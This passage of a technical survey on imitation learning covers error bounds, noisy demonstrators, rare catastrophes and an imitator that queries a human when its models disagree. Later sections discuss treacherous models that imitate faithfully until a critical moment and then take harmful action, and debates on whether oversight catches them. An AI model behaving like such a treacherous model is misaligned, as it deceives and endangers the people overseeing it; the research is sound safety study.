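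The second condition fails for deterministic demonstrators, because the rounded action jumps at the edge of each bin. With evenly spaced bins the jumps are small, and a weaker version of the condition can hold. Learned rounding schemes, whose representative actions are fitted to the data, are riskier. In one example, the average rounding error on the demonstrator's actions is of order ε_q, but the rounded policy loses a fixed share of the reward at every step, however small ε_q is.

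The learner can avoid the condition by also learning a model of the system. It simulates a whole run from the starting state, then carries out the simulated actions without observing the states it actually reaches. This reduces the rounding term to H · ε_q, the best possible order, but requires a model that is accurate over the entire run.

### When no candidate matches the demonstrator

Misspecification means that the learner cannot represent the demonstrator's policy (realizability fails), for example because it sees less than the demonstrator, has a different body or uses too small a network. Ross and Bagnell's H²ε bound still holds, but ε no longer falls to zero with more data.

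Log-loss training can fail to find the best candidate. Suppose the demonstrator is a driver who makes 100 decisions per trip, and one trip in 1,000 is foggy. Candidate A copies the driver perfectly in clear weather but gives each of the driver's actions in fog a probability of only 0.1. Candidate B gives each of the driver's actions a probability of 0.998 in all weather. The average log loss per trip is 0.23 for A and 0.20 for B, so with enough data training picks B, even though B departs from the driver's actions on about 18% of trips and A on only about 0.1%.

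Rohatgi bounds the damage. Leaving out a minor term and constant factors,

D_H²(P̂, P_E) ≤ log(|Π|/δ)/n + (H · log W/δ) · min_{π∈Π} D_H²(P_π, P_E)

Here W is the largest ratio between the probabilities that the demonstrator and a candidate give to the same action, which is 10 in the example. The first term still shrinks with more data, but the second, which multiplies the best candidate's distance by H, does not. If W is infinite, the bound gives no guarantee. A candidate that gives zero probability to even one recorded action has infinite log loss, so training ranks it below any candidate that gives them all positive probability, however badly that candidate performs.

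A different method, the ρ-estimator, compares candidates in pairs on whole trajectories and limits the influence of any one trajectory. It replaces the factor of H with a constant but requires too much computation to be practical. Rohatgi also proves that methods that sum a separate loss for each step cannot avoid a factor of order H in general. But in the example used for the proof, the best candidate's distance is only 2^(−H), so it is weak evidence about larger mismatches.

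In *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) let the learner practice in the environment to find out which of its unavoidable mistakes substantially reduce its reward. They first prove that a method given full knowledge of the environment keeps the loss within a fixed multiple of H times the best candidate's distance from the demonstrator, plus an error from limited data. This distance measures the difference in how often the two policies visit each state-action pair. But the method must compare every pair of candidates, which is impossible for neural networks. They also cite a result that in the worst case any method may need on the order of 2^H queries, even if it can query how much reward the demonstrator would earn after any action.

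The practical algorithm GUITAR starts its practice runs in states taken from the demonstrations or other data. With unlimited demonstrations, its loss is at most Hε_Π plus terms that more computation can reduce. Under the least favorable reward, ε_Π measures how far the largest improvement a candidate policy can achieve in the demonstrator's states falls short of the largest improvement any action could bring there. The bound grows linearly with H only if ε_Π stays constant. Since ε_Π can be as large as H, the worst case is still quadratic.

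Practice in the demonstrator's states can be wasted if the learner cannot reach those states itself. For example, a humanoid robot that can finish a backflip from the halfway point may be unable to get that far. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues therefore recommend starting practice from states that the best policy the learner can represent would visit. They tested this on tasks that included a maze where a barrier blocked a simulated four-legged robot from following the demonstrator's route. Starting from states the robot could reach worked better than starting from the demonstrator's states.

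### The closest copy may be the worst

In *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that an imperfect imitator chosen for its resemblance to a person can fail where a less similar one would succeed. In his example, a person stacks blocks in about three seconds and succeeds 95% of the time, and the pile collapses the other 5%. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks but can knock them over just as the person does. Christiano points out that, by many measures of similarity, the robot that best imitates the person is one that fails every time.

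The distances used in the theorems mostly bear this out. The table treats fast success, slow success and collapse as the three possible trajectories.

| Robot's behavior | Success rate | TV to the person | D_H² to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always knocks the blocks over | 0% | 0.95 | 1.55 |
| Stacks slowly, fails 5% of the time | 95% | 0.95 | 1.90 |
| Always stacks slowly | 100% | 1 | 2 |

The Hellinger distance and the KL divergence with the robot's distribution first both favor the robot that always fails. That KL divergence is infinite for any robot that ever stacks slowly. Total variation is the same for the first two robots.

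The example is consistent with the inequality J(π_E) − J(π̂) ≤ R · TV. If a finished pile is worth one point, the inequality limits each robot's loss to 0.95 points. The robot that always fails loses exactly that much, and the second robot loses nothing. Training cannot make the distance small in this example, a case the log-loss theorem excludes by assuming realizability. Even the ρ-estimator's guarantee is vacuous here, because the best candidate's squared Hellinger distance from the demonstrator is 1.55 out of a possible 2.

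Choosing the slow robot requires some knowledge of the goal. If the pile has to stand within three seconds, stacking slowly is no better than failing. The theorems hold without assumptions about the goal, so they cannot be used to tell which departures from the demonstrator are harmless. Christiano considers it sensible to fall back on maximizing a score, either for the outcome or for how well the robot's actions reproduce the intended behavior, though he would like to avoid the problems maximization causes.

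Another option is to change the demonstrations, for example by having the person operate the robot by remote control. The demonstrations are then slow too, and the robot can come close to them. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, also on Arbital, suggests that researchers already do something similar when they choose tasks that current systems can perform in ways they can imitate. Even then, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues note that wear and manufacturing differences can prevent a robot from reproducing demonstrations recorded on another robot of the same model.

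## How the demonstrator's own mistakes enter the bound

The argument that limits lost reward also limits how much harm an imitator adds to its demonstrator's. If c(τ) is the harm done in a run, on a scale from 0 to C, then

E_π̂[c] ≤ E_{π_E}[c] + C · TV(P_E, P̂)

The demonstrator's rate of harm enters the bound with a coefficient of one, and the learning error is added to it. If the driver scrapes another car on 2% of trips and the total variation distance is 0.04, the program scrapes one on at most 6% of trips. If the driver's rate is 20%, the limit is 24%. The driver's rate is not multiplied when the task is longer or the imitator is less accurate, whereas optimization against a flawed reward can produce a mistake far more often than any person makes it.

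A program that copies a dangerous turn adds nothing to the error rate ε, while a program that takes the turn safely does.

### Random slips and systematic errors

A driver might press the wrong pedal once in a thousand decisions and roll through a particular stop sign on every trip. A perfect copy of the driver makes both mistakes at the same rates. Pressing the wrong pedal is a random slip, and a learner could use the recordings to remove it, because the driver presses the right pedal far more often in similar situations.

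Zhang and colleagues prove this for a single demonstrator who picks an action at random with probability ρ and otherwise takes the best one. With four actions and ρ = 0.2, the demonstrator chooses the best action 85% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. An imitator that learns these proportions and then takes the most probable action always chooses the best one.

Always taking the most probable action removes an error only if the error is less common than the correct action. If a driver fails to signal at 60% of turns, a program that follows this rule never signals. Combining several demonstrators doesn't help if they make the same mistake, and Abreu and colleagues note that non-experts in a subject often share misconceptions about it. Faithful copying can then beat every individual only if people write mostly about what they know, as with the lawyers and cryptographers. With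 two demonstrators, the one who supplies more of the data on a question must also answer it better, on average over the test questions.

The stop sign is harder, because recordings cannot show whether the driver intends to roll through it. The driver may want to save time, or may never have noticed the sign. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", a rule that turns the reward function into a policy. For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. Even perfect knowledge of how the driver behaves therefore rules out no goal. Three explanations fit every possible driver:

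- The driver wants nothing and would act the same way whatever the reward.
- The driver wants to take exactly the actions they take, and chooses perfectly.
- The driver wants to avoid exactly those actions, and always chooses the worst one.

Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. These three explanations are only slightly longer to describe than the policy itself, while a realistic account of human goals and biases is more complicated. Reversing both the goals and the planner in the realistic account gives another explanation that is about as simple and fits the behavior equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs assumptions about what people want or how they err, which observation alone cannot supply.

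More data does not help either. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) considers two worlds that produce identical records but have different correct actions. A learner that sees only the records must choose each action with the same probability in both worlds. The probabilities of the two correct actions add to at most 1, so in at least one world the learner is wrong at least half the time.

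*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) proves that an observer who sees only actions may be unable to tell a biased person from an unbiased one acting in a different environment. Asking the demonstrator or changing the situation can reveal the difference. For confirmation bias, which depends on what the person already believes, a series of trials without rewards lets the observer tell the two apart.

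Plain imitation doesn't require working out what the driver wants. If the driver sometimes rolls through a stop sign, the program will do so about as often. The performance guarantee still holds because it is relative to the driver's own performance, including those mistakes.

### Why good demonstrators can be easier to imitate

Syed and Schapire asked whether the quality of the demonstrator affects how much reward the imitator loses. Their demonstrator may act partly at random, while the imitator is deterministic. At every step, the probability that the imitator's action differs from the one the demonstrator actually takes is at most ε. If R_max is the largest reward for one step, then for any demonstrator

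J(π_E) − J(π̂) ≤ 2√ε · H² · R_max

If the demonstrator falls short of the best possible policy by Δ, then also

J(π_E) − J(π̂) ≤ 4εH³ · R_max + Δ

Halving ε halves the part of the near-optimal bound that depends on learning, while the √ε bound halves only when ε is cut to a quarter. But the near-optimal bound has an extra factor of H, so even for a perfect demonstrator it is tighter only when ε is below 1/(4H²), or one error in 40,000 decisions for H = 100. If Δ is more than a quarter of the maximum total reward, the near-optimal bound is never tighter.

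The table uses H = 100, R_max = 1 and Δ = 5.

| ε | 2√ε · H² | 4εH³ + Δ | εH² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 632 | 4,005 | 10 |
| 0.00001 | 63 | 45 | 0.1 |
| 0.000001 | 20 | 9 | 0.01 |

The last column gives Ross and Bagnell's limit, which is smaller at every ε than the limits from Syed and Schapire's two theorems. It also holds in this setting, because if every action in a run is the one a deterministic imitator would choose, the imitator produces that run at least as often as the demonstrator does.

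The explanation of why good demonstrators are easier to imitate is still useful. However, suppose an optimal demonstrator chooses at random between two equally good actions in every state. A deterministic imitator must pick one, so its error rate is at least ½ and every bound in the table is useless, even though the imitator loses nothing by picking either action.

An intermediate step in their proof makes this more general. Suppose that in every state the demonstrator takes the imitator's action with probability at least 1 − ε₁, where ε₁ is less than 1/H. Then

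J(π_E) − J(π̂) ≤ [ε₁H/(1 − ε₁H)] · Δ

The imitator could do much worse than the demonstrator only if the demonstrator's occasional departures from its usual behavior earned enough to make up for that behavior. A near-optimal demonstrator can gain little this way, since no policy earns more than the optimum. With H = 100, ε₁ = 0.001 and Δ = 5, the loss is at most 0.56 points, compared with 10 points under the εH² bound. If Δ = 0, the loss is zero.

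Good demonstrators also reduce the amount of data needed. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, study tasks with a single decision, such as answering a question, and rewards between 0 and 1. Up to constant factors, the loss of log-loss cloning is at most

√(Δ · log(|Π|/δ)/n) + log(n) · log(|Π|/δ)/n

For an optimal demonstrator, the loss shrinks like 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, even if the demonstrator chooses at random among many right answers. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations and 99% confidence, the exact bound is about 0.011 for an optimal demonstrator and 0.11 for an arbitrary one. The argument is similar to the one for deterministic demonstrators. An optimal demonstrator never gives a wrong answer, so any probability the imitator gives to wrong answers is added in full to the squared Hellinger distance.

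### Matching the demonstrator without its slips

An engineer may want the program to drive as the driver would without random slips. Sriraman and colleagues model the recorded demonstrator as a mixture:

π_η = (1 − η) · π_c + η · ν

At each step, the demonstrator follows a clean policy π_c with probability 1 − η and otherwise draws an action from a noise distribution ν. The goal is to match π_c, but the learner's training data come only from the resulting mixture, π_η.

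A learner that has only recordings can need an enormous number of them. If the clean policy and the candidates are deterministic, then with high probability a version of log-loss cloning that accounts for the noise achieves, up to constant factors,

D_H²(P̂, P_c) ≤ (1 − η)^(−H−2) · log(|Π|/δ)/n

The factor (1 − η)^(−H) is one over the probability that a run contains no noise. It shows how many times more demonstrations the learner needs than it would with a clean demonstrator:

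| Noise rate η | H = 100 | H = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | about 23,000 |
| 0.1 | about 38,000 | 6 × 10⁴⁵ |

Noise matters little while η is well below 1/H, but beyond that point the performance loss grows very quickly. Sriraman and colleagues prove that no method using only recordings can avoid this growth in the worst case, even when given the exact values of η and ν.

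One example is a chain of states. In each state, one action leads to the next state and any other leads to a dead end, where the run stays. Two candidate policies agree everywhere except in the last state of the chain. With η = 0.01 and H = 1,000, noise leads so many recorded runs to a dead end that only about one in 23,000 reaches the last state, so almost none of the recordings help to tell the two policies apart. Without noise, the policies would differ on every run.

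The ordinary log-loss guarantee has no factor of H, but this is not a contradiction, because that guarantee compares the imitator with the noisy demonstrator rather than the clean policy. Suppose the chain gives one point for the correct action in the last state. The clean policy always scores one point, while the noisy demonstrator averages about 0.00004. An imitator that always scores zero is within 0.00004 points of the noisy demonstrator, as the ordinary guarantee allows, but a full point below the clean policy. Nearly all of that one-point gap is the demonstrator's own shortfall, which the ordinary guarantee does not measure.

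Querying the noisy demonstrator on the learner's own states, as DAgger does, avoids the problem, because a slip then spoils one label instead of the rest of the run. Sriraman and colleagues propose an algorithm called NAIL, which keeps a weight for every candidate policy:

1. The learner makes a run with the weighted mixture of the candidates.
2. The noisy demonstrator labels every state in the run.
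3. Candidates whose noisy versions give the labels higher probability gain weight.

To bring the squared Hellinger distance from the clean policy down to d, NAIL needs at most on the order of H² · log|Π|/[(1 − η)²d²] runs, even if the clean policy acts partly at random. In practice, H² can be larger than the exponential factor (1 − η)^(−H). At η = 0.01 and H = 1,000, H² is a million and the exponential factor is about 23,000. The exponential factor overtakes H² at about 1,450 steps, and at 2,000 steps it is more than 100 times as large.

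If the clean policy is deterministic, the bound for a variant of NAIL has no factor of H. The learner needs to know only that η is at most α and that ν gives no single action a probability above ρ, with α(1 + ρ) < 1. For α = 0.01, ρ = 0.01, a million candidates and 10,000 labeled runs, the proof implies that the learned policy departs from the clean one on at most about 0.3% of runs on average, whatever the task's length.

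The condition on ρ requires the slips to be spread over different actions. If the demonstrator's slips nearly always took the same form, ρ would be close to 1, and α would have to be below about one half. Without these conditions, the clean policy can be impossible to identify. For example, if a demonstrator takes one action 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the rarer action may always be a slip, or the demonstrator may choose it deliberately about 5% of the time and slip at a rate of 5%.

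### Experiments with noisy teachers

Sriraman and colleagues tested these ideas on small language models. In one task, a model added 31 numbers modulo 7 and wrote down each running total. The noisy teacher replaced each total with a random digit 20% of the time, and after the first wrong total it produced only random digits. About 0.3% of its recorded solutions had no errors.

With this teacher, NAIL reached perfect accuracy, while log-loss cloning learned nothing even after more than a million solutions. Standard on-policy distillation also failed, because it samples the student's text at random. The student soon writes a wrong total, and the teacher's feedback is useless after that. The NAIL versions tested train by gradient descent and avoid many of these errors by having the student always write its most probable token. With clean recordings, cloning learned fastest. In some intermediate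 cases, a little noise improved cloning, perhaps because it showed the student unusual situations.

The other task was GSM8K, which consists of grade-school mathematics problems. The teacher solved 59.89% of them at a sampling temperature of 1 and none at a temperature of 4, where its text often broke down into random characters. The student started at 9.09%. With the temperature-1 teacher, the better online methods reached about 40%, and all of them clearly beat cloning. With the temperature-4 teacher, cloning and standard on-policy distillation ended at 0%, while NAIL rose above the student's starting score. According to the main text, only one of NAIL's two versions did so, but according to the appendix, both did. A student can learn from such a teacher because a higher temperature evens out the teacher's probabilities without changing their order.

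The experiments were meant to explain why on-policy distillation often beats cloning in practice. The results support querying the teacher on the student's own text, but the standard method failed with the noisy teacher in both tasks, so noise can explain only part of this advantage. The addition task is also deliberately harsh, since real teachers can often recover from an early mistake.

### Assuming structure in what counts as correct

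Realizability is a strong assumption for written answers. A mathematics problem can have millions of correct solutions, and one of the candidates would have to model how a particular student chooses among them. Joshi and colleagues instead assume that the rule for what counts as correct belongs to a known finite set 𝓡, and they let the demonstrator choose among correct answers in any way.

Log-loss training can fail under this assumption. Suppose the true rule accepts 101 answers to a question, a rival rule accepts 100, and the only answer they share is the one the demonstrator always gives. The learner chooses between two policies, each of which picks uniformly at random among the answers one rule accepts. The rival's policy gives the demonstrated answer a probability of 1/100 instead of 1/101, so it has lower log loss however many demonstrations there are. Training therefore selects the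 rival's policy, which is right only 1% of the time.

Their own method keeps a weight for every rule in 𝓡. If the demonstrator is always correct, it works as follows:

1. The learner gives the answer that the rules with the most total weight accept.
2. The demonstrator gives a correct answer, without grading the learner's.
3. The learner discards every rule that rejects the demonstrator's answer.
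4. It doubles the weight of each remaining rule that rejects the learner's answer.

The total weight never grows, because the learner's answer had at least as much support as the demonstrator's, so the discarded weight is at least as large as the weight added by doubling. The true rule is never discarded, and its weight doubles each time the learner is wrong. Since the total starts at |𝓡|, the learner can make at most log₂|𝓡| mistakes, or 19 for a million rules, even though it never finds out which of its answers were wrong. If it may give nine answers to each question and only one must be correct, the limit for a million rules falls to six.

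For demonstrators who make mistakes, a softer version lowers the weight of a rule instead of discarding it. Up to constant factors, its loss relative to the demonstrator after n demonstrations is at most

√(Δ · log|𝓡|/n) + log|𝓡|/n

Δ is again the demonstrator's shortfall, and the bound does not depend on how many answers are possible. However, the guarantee covers only rewards in 𝓡, whereas a close copy of the demonstrator performs nearly as well as the demonstrator under any bounded reward. The method must also keep a weight for every rule, which is impractical if the rules are all possible settings of a large neural network.

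## Bounding rare and disastrous events

A program can have a small average loss and still cause disasters far more often than the driver it imitates. Suppose the driver causes a fatal crash on one trip in a billion, and the total variation distance between the driver's trips and the program's is 0.001. The bound then allows the program a fatal crash on about one trip in a thousand, a million times the driver's rate. A program can reach this limit by copying the driver exactly on 99.9% of trips and crashing on the rest.

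If the reward is one point for an undamaged arrival, this program loses a thousandth of a point per trip. Under this reward, which ranges from 0 to 1, a fatal crash scores no worse than a dented bumper. If a fatal crash instead loses a million points, R is a million and the bound on the loss is 1,000 points per trip.

More recordings help, but slowly. In the earlier example with a million candidate policies, 10,000 recorded trips bring the squared Hellinger distance down to about 0.0037 with 99% confidence, so an event that the driver never causes can still have a probability of about 0.0037 under the program. Lowering that limit to 10⁻⁹ takes about 37 billion recorded trips. Testing also takes a very large number of trips, since a tester needs about three billion without a fatal crash to be 95% confident that the rate is below 10⁻⁹.

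### What the KL divergence adds

A better limit for rare events comes from KL(P̂‖P_E), the KL divergence with the imitator's distribution first. Let p be the event's probability under the demonstrator and q its probability under the imitator. Sort all trajectories into two groups, those with the event and those without it. Merging outcomes never increases a KL divergence, so

KL(P̂‖P_E) ≥ q · log(q/p) + (1−q) · log[(1−q)/(1−p)]

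The terms that contain only q add up to at least −log 2, the value they reach at q = ½. The term −(1−q) · log(1−p) is never negative, so dropping it is safe. This leaves KL ≥ q · log(1/p) − log 2, or

q ≤ (KL + log 2) / log(1/p)

For p = 10⁻⁹ and KL = 1, the limit is 1.69/20.7, or about 8%, while Pinsker's inequality gives a limit of 71%. The table also shows the limit from the unsimplified inequality.

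| Demonstrator's probability p | Simplified limit at KL = 1 | Exact limit at KL = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 25% | 22% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 12% | 9.5% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 8.2% | 5.9% |
| 10⁻¹⁸ | 4.1% | 2.7% |

The limit falls only logarithmically as p shrinks. Cutting it from 8.2% to 0.82% requires an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹⁰ under the demonstrator. Reducing the divergence lowers the limit more, though the simplified formula does not show this. At KL = 0.001 and p = 10⁻⁹, the exact limit is about 0.01%, while the simplified one is still above 3%. If p is zero, any finite divergence implies that q is also zero, which a limit based on total variation cannot guarantee.

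KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Log-loss training reduces KL(P_E‖P̂), which averages over the driver's trips, and these include practically no fatal crashes. For the program that crashes on 0.1% of trips, this divergence is only 0.001, even if the driver never crashes. The reverse divergence, KL(P̂‖P_E), is 0.013 for p = 10⁻⁹ and infinite for p = 0.

KL(P̂‖P_E) is lenient in a different way, because it increases only slightly when the imitator leaves out something the demonstrator rarely does. If the driver takes a scenic road on one trip in a thousand and the program never does, the divergence is 0.001. But if the program sometimes leaves out a necessary reaction, such as stopping for pedestrians when the driver always does, the divergence is infinite, because the program produces trips the driver never would.

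On-policy distillation minimizes the divergence in this order, but it estimates the divergence from the student's own samples, which will seldom include a disaster with a probability of one in a million.

### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) designed an imitator with a bound on this divergence. They assume that the world never resets, even during training, whereas the theorems in the previous sections rely on separate runs that each start afresh. Their examples are a driving program, which can learn from its crashes only if it gets a new car after each one, and a sales representative, who can't restart a relationship with a client. The imitator begins with no data, and its training and use form one continuous run.

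The imitator keeps a set of models of the demonstrator, each with a weight that expresses how plausible it is. At every step it does the following:

1. It ranks the models by weight. A model belongs to the top set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all models ranked above it. The designer chooses α, and the top set never contains more than 1/α models.
2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives to that action.
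3. It takes each action with this lowest probability. The probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the leftover probability θ it asks the demonstrator to act instead.
4. If the demonstrator acted, it multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to the demonstrator's action, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

For example, suppose the program has four models of how the driver approaches a yellow light.

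| Model | Weight | Brake | Coast | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0.099 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With α = 0.01, model D is too unlikely to enter the top set. The lowest probabilities among the other three models are 0.2 for braking, 0.3 for coasting and 0 for accelerating, so the program asks the driver the remaining half of the time. It never accelerates on its own, because A and B both give accelerating zero probability. With α = 0.0001, D joins the top set, the lowest probability for every action is zero, and the program always asks.

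In DAgger, the learner also queries the demonstrator, but it acts first and collects the correct action as a label. Here the demonstrator takes over before the doubtful action happens.

### What the theorems guarantee

The proof depends on the demonstrator's true policy being in the top set. While it is there, the lowest probability for an action is at most the true probability π_E(a). The demonstrator's own turns add θ · π_E(a), so the action's total probability is at most (1 + θ) · π_E(a). Multiplying over the steps of a run gives

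P̂(τ) / P_E(τ) ≤ (1 + θ₁)(1 + θ₂) … (1 + θ_t)

If the query probabilities summed to at most 1 on every possible run, no event could be more than e ≈ 2.7 times as likely under the imitator as under the demonstrator. An event with probability 10⁻⁹ under the demonstrator would have probability below 3 × 10⁻⁹ under the imitator.

Cohen and colleagues can't prove anything that strong, because their limit on queries holds only on average. Let w be the weight that the imitator initially gives to the true policy, and |A| the number of actions. Their main results are:

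- **Queries become rare.** The expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most s = |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12). The query probability therefore approaches zero, although the total number of queries can be infinite.
- **The truth stays in the top set.** With probability at least 1 − α/w, the true policy never leaves it.
- **The imitator converges.** As long as the true policy stays in the top set, the imitator's action probabilities approach the demonstrator's.
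- **The divergence grows slowly.** Under the same condition, KL(P̂‖P_E) over t steps grows at most in proportion to t^(2/3), so the divergence per step approaches zero.
- **Unlikely events stay unlikely.** If q is the probability that an event happens within t steps while the true policy stays in the top set, then q · exp[−(t²s/q)^(1/3)] ≤ p.

The last two results also require that the world and the demonstrator respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it.

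For very small p, the final inequality limits q to roughly t²s/[log(1/p)]³. This limit goes to zero as p does, but extremely slowly. In a favorable case with two actions, w = ½, α = 0.005 and t = 100, p must be below about 10^(−42,800) to guarantee that q is at most 1%, and the theorem gives no guarantee for a one-in-a-billion event. The logarithm appears because a rare event could coincide with an unusually long period of queries, during which the factors in the product keep multiplying.

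The theorem is most useful when p is zero, since q is then zero too. But the true policy may still drop out of the top set, which can add as much as α/w (1% in the example) to the probability of a disaster. Lowering α to reduce α/w to 10⁻⁹ multiplies the limit on queries by 10²¹.

Cohen and colleagues point out that their result, unlike earlier ones, doesn't require a limit on how bad an outcome can be. In their view, people keep the chance of most truly devastating events well below 1%, so an increase from one in a billion to 1% should worry us far more than one from 1% to 2%. A demonstrator may have an arbitrarily good reason for never letting something happen.

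### A test with fussy clients

Cohen and colleagues tried the method on a simulated travel agency. The demonstrator recommends restaurants to three clients by deciding on four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. For each client and feature, the probability of a yes is 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 3¹², or 531,441, possible models. A client quits once the recommendations fit some other set of probabilities more than 100 times as well as they fit the set the client wants.

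With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator made an average of 487 queries in 32,768 steps, with a standard deviation of about 53 over 20 runs. No client ever quit. Most steps involved no client and required no decision, so it is fairer to count queries as a share of the roughly 12,300 requests, which is about 4%. The imitator was still cautious after 1,000 steps of one run. The models in its top set gave one recommendation probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44, and it used the lowest, 0.11.

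The experiment shows that the method can need far fewer queries than the theory allows. If all models start with equal weight, the limit s is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, enough to allow a query at every step. But the true policy was one of the candidates, and 20 runs without a loss are compatible, at 95% confidence, with losing a client in up to 14% of runs. The result is not direct evidence about one-in-a-billion events.

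### Objections to the method

Cohen and colleagues name realizability, the assumption that one of the candidate models is correct, as one of two main weaknesses in their approach. A computer model of a person will never match the person exactly, and if no candidate is correct, nothing guarantees that a model in the top set will veto a bad action. They suggest that a good approximation might be enough, but they don't prove it.

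The designer also has to choose α, which should be a few orders of magnitude smaller than w. This requires an estimate of w, and they have no general advice on how to make one. Because α has to be smaller than w, the limit on queries grows with at least the fourth power of 1/w. They propose starting with a period in which the demonstrator makes every decision, which usually eliminates many models and raises the weight of the true one.

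Cohen presented the work on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021). Inner alignment is the problem of ensuring that a trained model pursues the objective it was trained on. A model with other goals might imitate a person perfectly until it has a chance to act on those goals. Cohen argued that such a model cannot do much harm if the true model is also in the top set, because the two models would disagree at the critical moment and the imitator would ask for help.

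Paul Christiano questioned the number of queries, using an example with N models, one of which is correct, and N decisions. At one unknown decision, all the wrong models agree on a catastrophic action. At each of the others, a single wrong model objects to the correct action. The learner cannot tell these cases apart, so it has to ask every time. If each model has equal weight w = 1/N, the learner makes 1/w queries. Christiano thought that w for the correct model of a person could be below 2^(−10¹⁴).

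Cohen agreed that the method could do no better in this case, and said that the bound he had proved was worse. But he thought the case was unrealistic because most wrong models would fail early. If each query eliminated half of them, the number of queries would grow only with log(1/w). The difficult models are those that imitate the person well at first and fail only later.

Vanessa Kosoy sketched a method with a better bound on the number of queries when models are deterministic and there are two possible actions. Let ε be the total weight of the treacherous models and δ a lower bound on the weight of the true model. The learner acts only if the models predicting one action outweigh those predicting the other by more than ε, or if no remaining model predicts the other action. Otherwise it queries the demonstrator. At first each query eliminates about half of the remaining weight, and later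 at least one model, so the learner makes on the order of log(1/ε) + ε/δ queries.

Christiano accepted this for deterministic people but thought that ε/δ might be 2¹⁰⁰ or more, or about 10³⁰ queries. That would happen if a treacherous model took 100 fewer bits to describe than the honest one and shorter descriptions got more weight. Cohen expected the honest model to be shorter, because a treacherous one must compute both what the person would do and when to deviate. Christiano replied that part of a program can take more bits to describe than the whole, since a short program can generate a long one and run it. Neither had a proof, and the number of queries needed in practice depends heavily on who is right.

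Koen Holtman gave a counterexample in which the outcome depends on α. Ten billion models have equal weight, and all but the true one behave perfectly until the demonstrator is distracted, when they all select the same action, killing the demonstrator. With α = 10⁻⁴, the top set holds only 10,000 models, so it almost certainly excludes the true one, and the imitator kills the demonstrator. With α below 10⁻¹⁰, the top set includes every model, and the true one blocks the action. Cohen replied that a small enough α makes it arbitrarily likely that the true model stays in the set. Holtman then accepted that the method provably solves a version of the problem.

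Computing the weights is another obstacle. Cohen and colleagues note that the imitator is computable if the candidates are all programs that run in linear time, but that set is too large to use in practice. Ordinary neural network training searches for one good model and doesn't keep track of all the plausible ones. Evan Hubinger at first objected that the method assumed the problem away by treating the model as a perfect Bayesian. He withdrew the objection after Rohin Shah explained that the Bayesian calculation represents the training process, which can still select a treacherous model. But he continued to doubt that practical training could produce a suitable top set.

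Several separately trained networks could serve as a substitute, but Vladimir Mikulik warned in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* that they might all make the same mistakes. Cohen agreed and said he claimed a solution only in theory, for idealized Bayesian reasoning.

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) defends imitation against six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction, including the argument from deceptive models. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) proposes keeping a reward optimizer close to the cautious imitator, but acknowledges that the continuing need for human oversight may be a significant drawback.

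### How much help a learner needs

A learner that knows nothing about an irreversible world cannot be safe on its own, because one untried action may lead to permanent success and another to permanent failure, with nothing to distinguish them. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that even with a mentor, any algorithm in general either keeps asking for help constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that a learner could master if mistakes were harmless, both the rate of queries and the learner's added risk of catastrophe can approach zero.

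*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to earning high reward in a world with infinitely many states and no resets. Its learner asks for help in states unlike any it has seen, on the assumption that what it learns in one state carries over to similar ones. The learner's total regret over T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions of the state space. With ten dimensions, reducing the average regret per step to a tenth takes 10²² times as many steps. The guarantee again bounds an average, so it permits an early disaster with probability about equal to the average regret as a share of the maximum reward.

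### Stopping when the world has changed

A demonstrator isn't always available during training. SeqRejectron, the algorithm in *Learning When to Stop*, learns from recordings alone when to stop or hand over control. It uses ordinary demonstrations from one environment and recordings from a changed environment that show the demonstrator's states but not its actions. For example, a developer may have full data from its own cars but only dashcam videos from a new city.

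For deterministic policies, SeqRejectron picks one policy that fits all the demonstrations, along with a small group of "validators" that fit them equally well. When deployed, it follows the chosen policy until a validator disagrees, then stops. It uses the videos to choose validators that are likely to disagree before the policy departs from the demonstrator. The number of validators needed depends on the desired accuracy and confidence, but not on the length of the task or the number of candidate policies.

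With n recordings of each kind and a set Π of candidates, the probability of stopping in the original environment is at most on the order of √(log|Π|/n), up to a logarithmic factor. The loss before stopping in the new environment, as a share of the maximum loss, has a bound of the same order. This rate holds however much the environment changes, but the constants are large. With a million candidates, guaranteeing with 99% confidence that both quantities are at most 1.6% takes about 100 million recordings of each kind. If even the best candidate departs from the demonstrator on a fraction Δ of runs, both bounds rise by an amount on the order of √Δ.

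The experiments used a simplified version with 30 demonstrations, in which the demonstrator took over after a stop. The third column shows how much of the performance gap between plain cloning and the demonstrator this version closed in the changed environment.

| Task | Change | Gap closed | Runs with a handover in the original environment |
|---|---|---|---|
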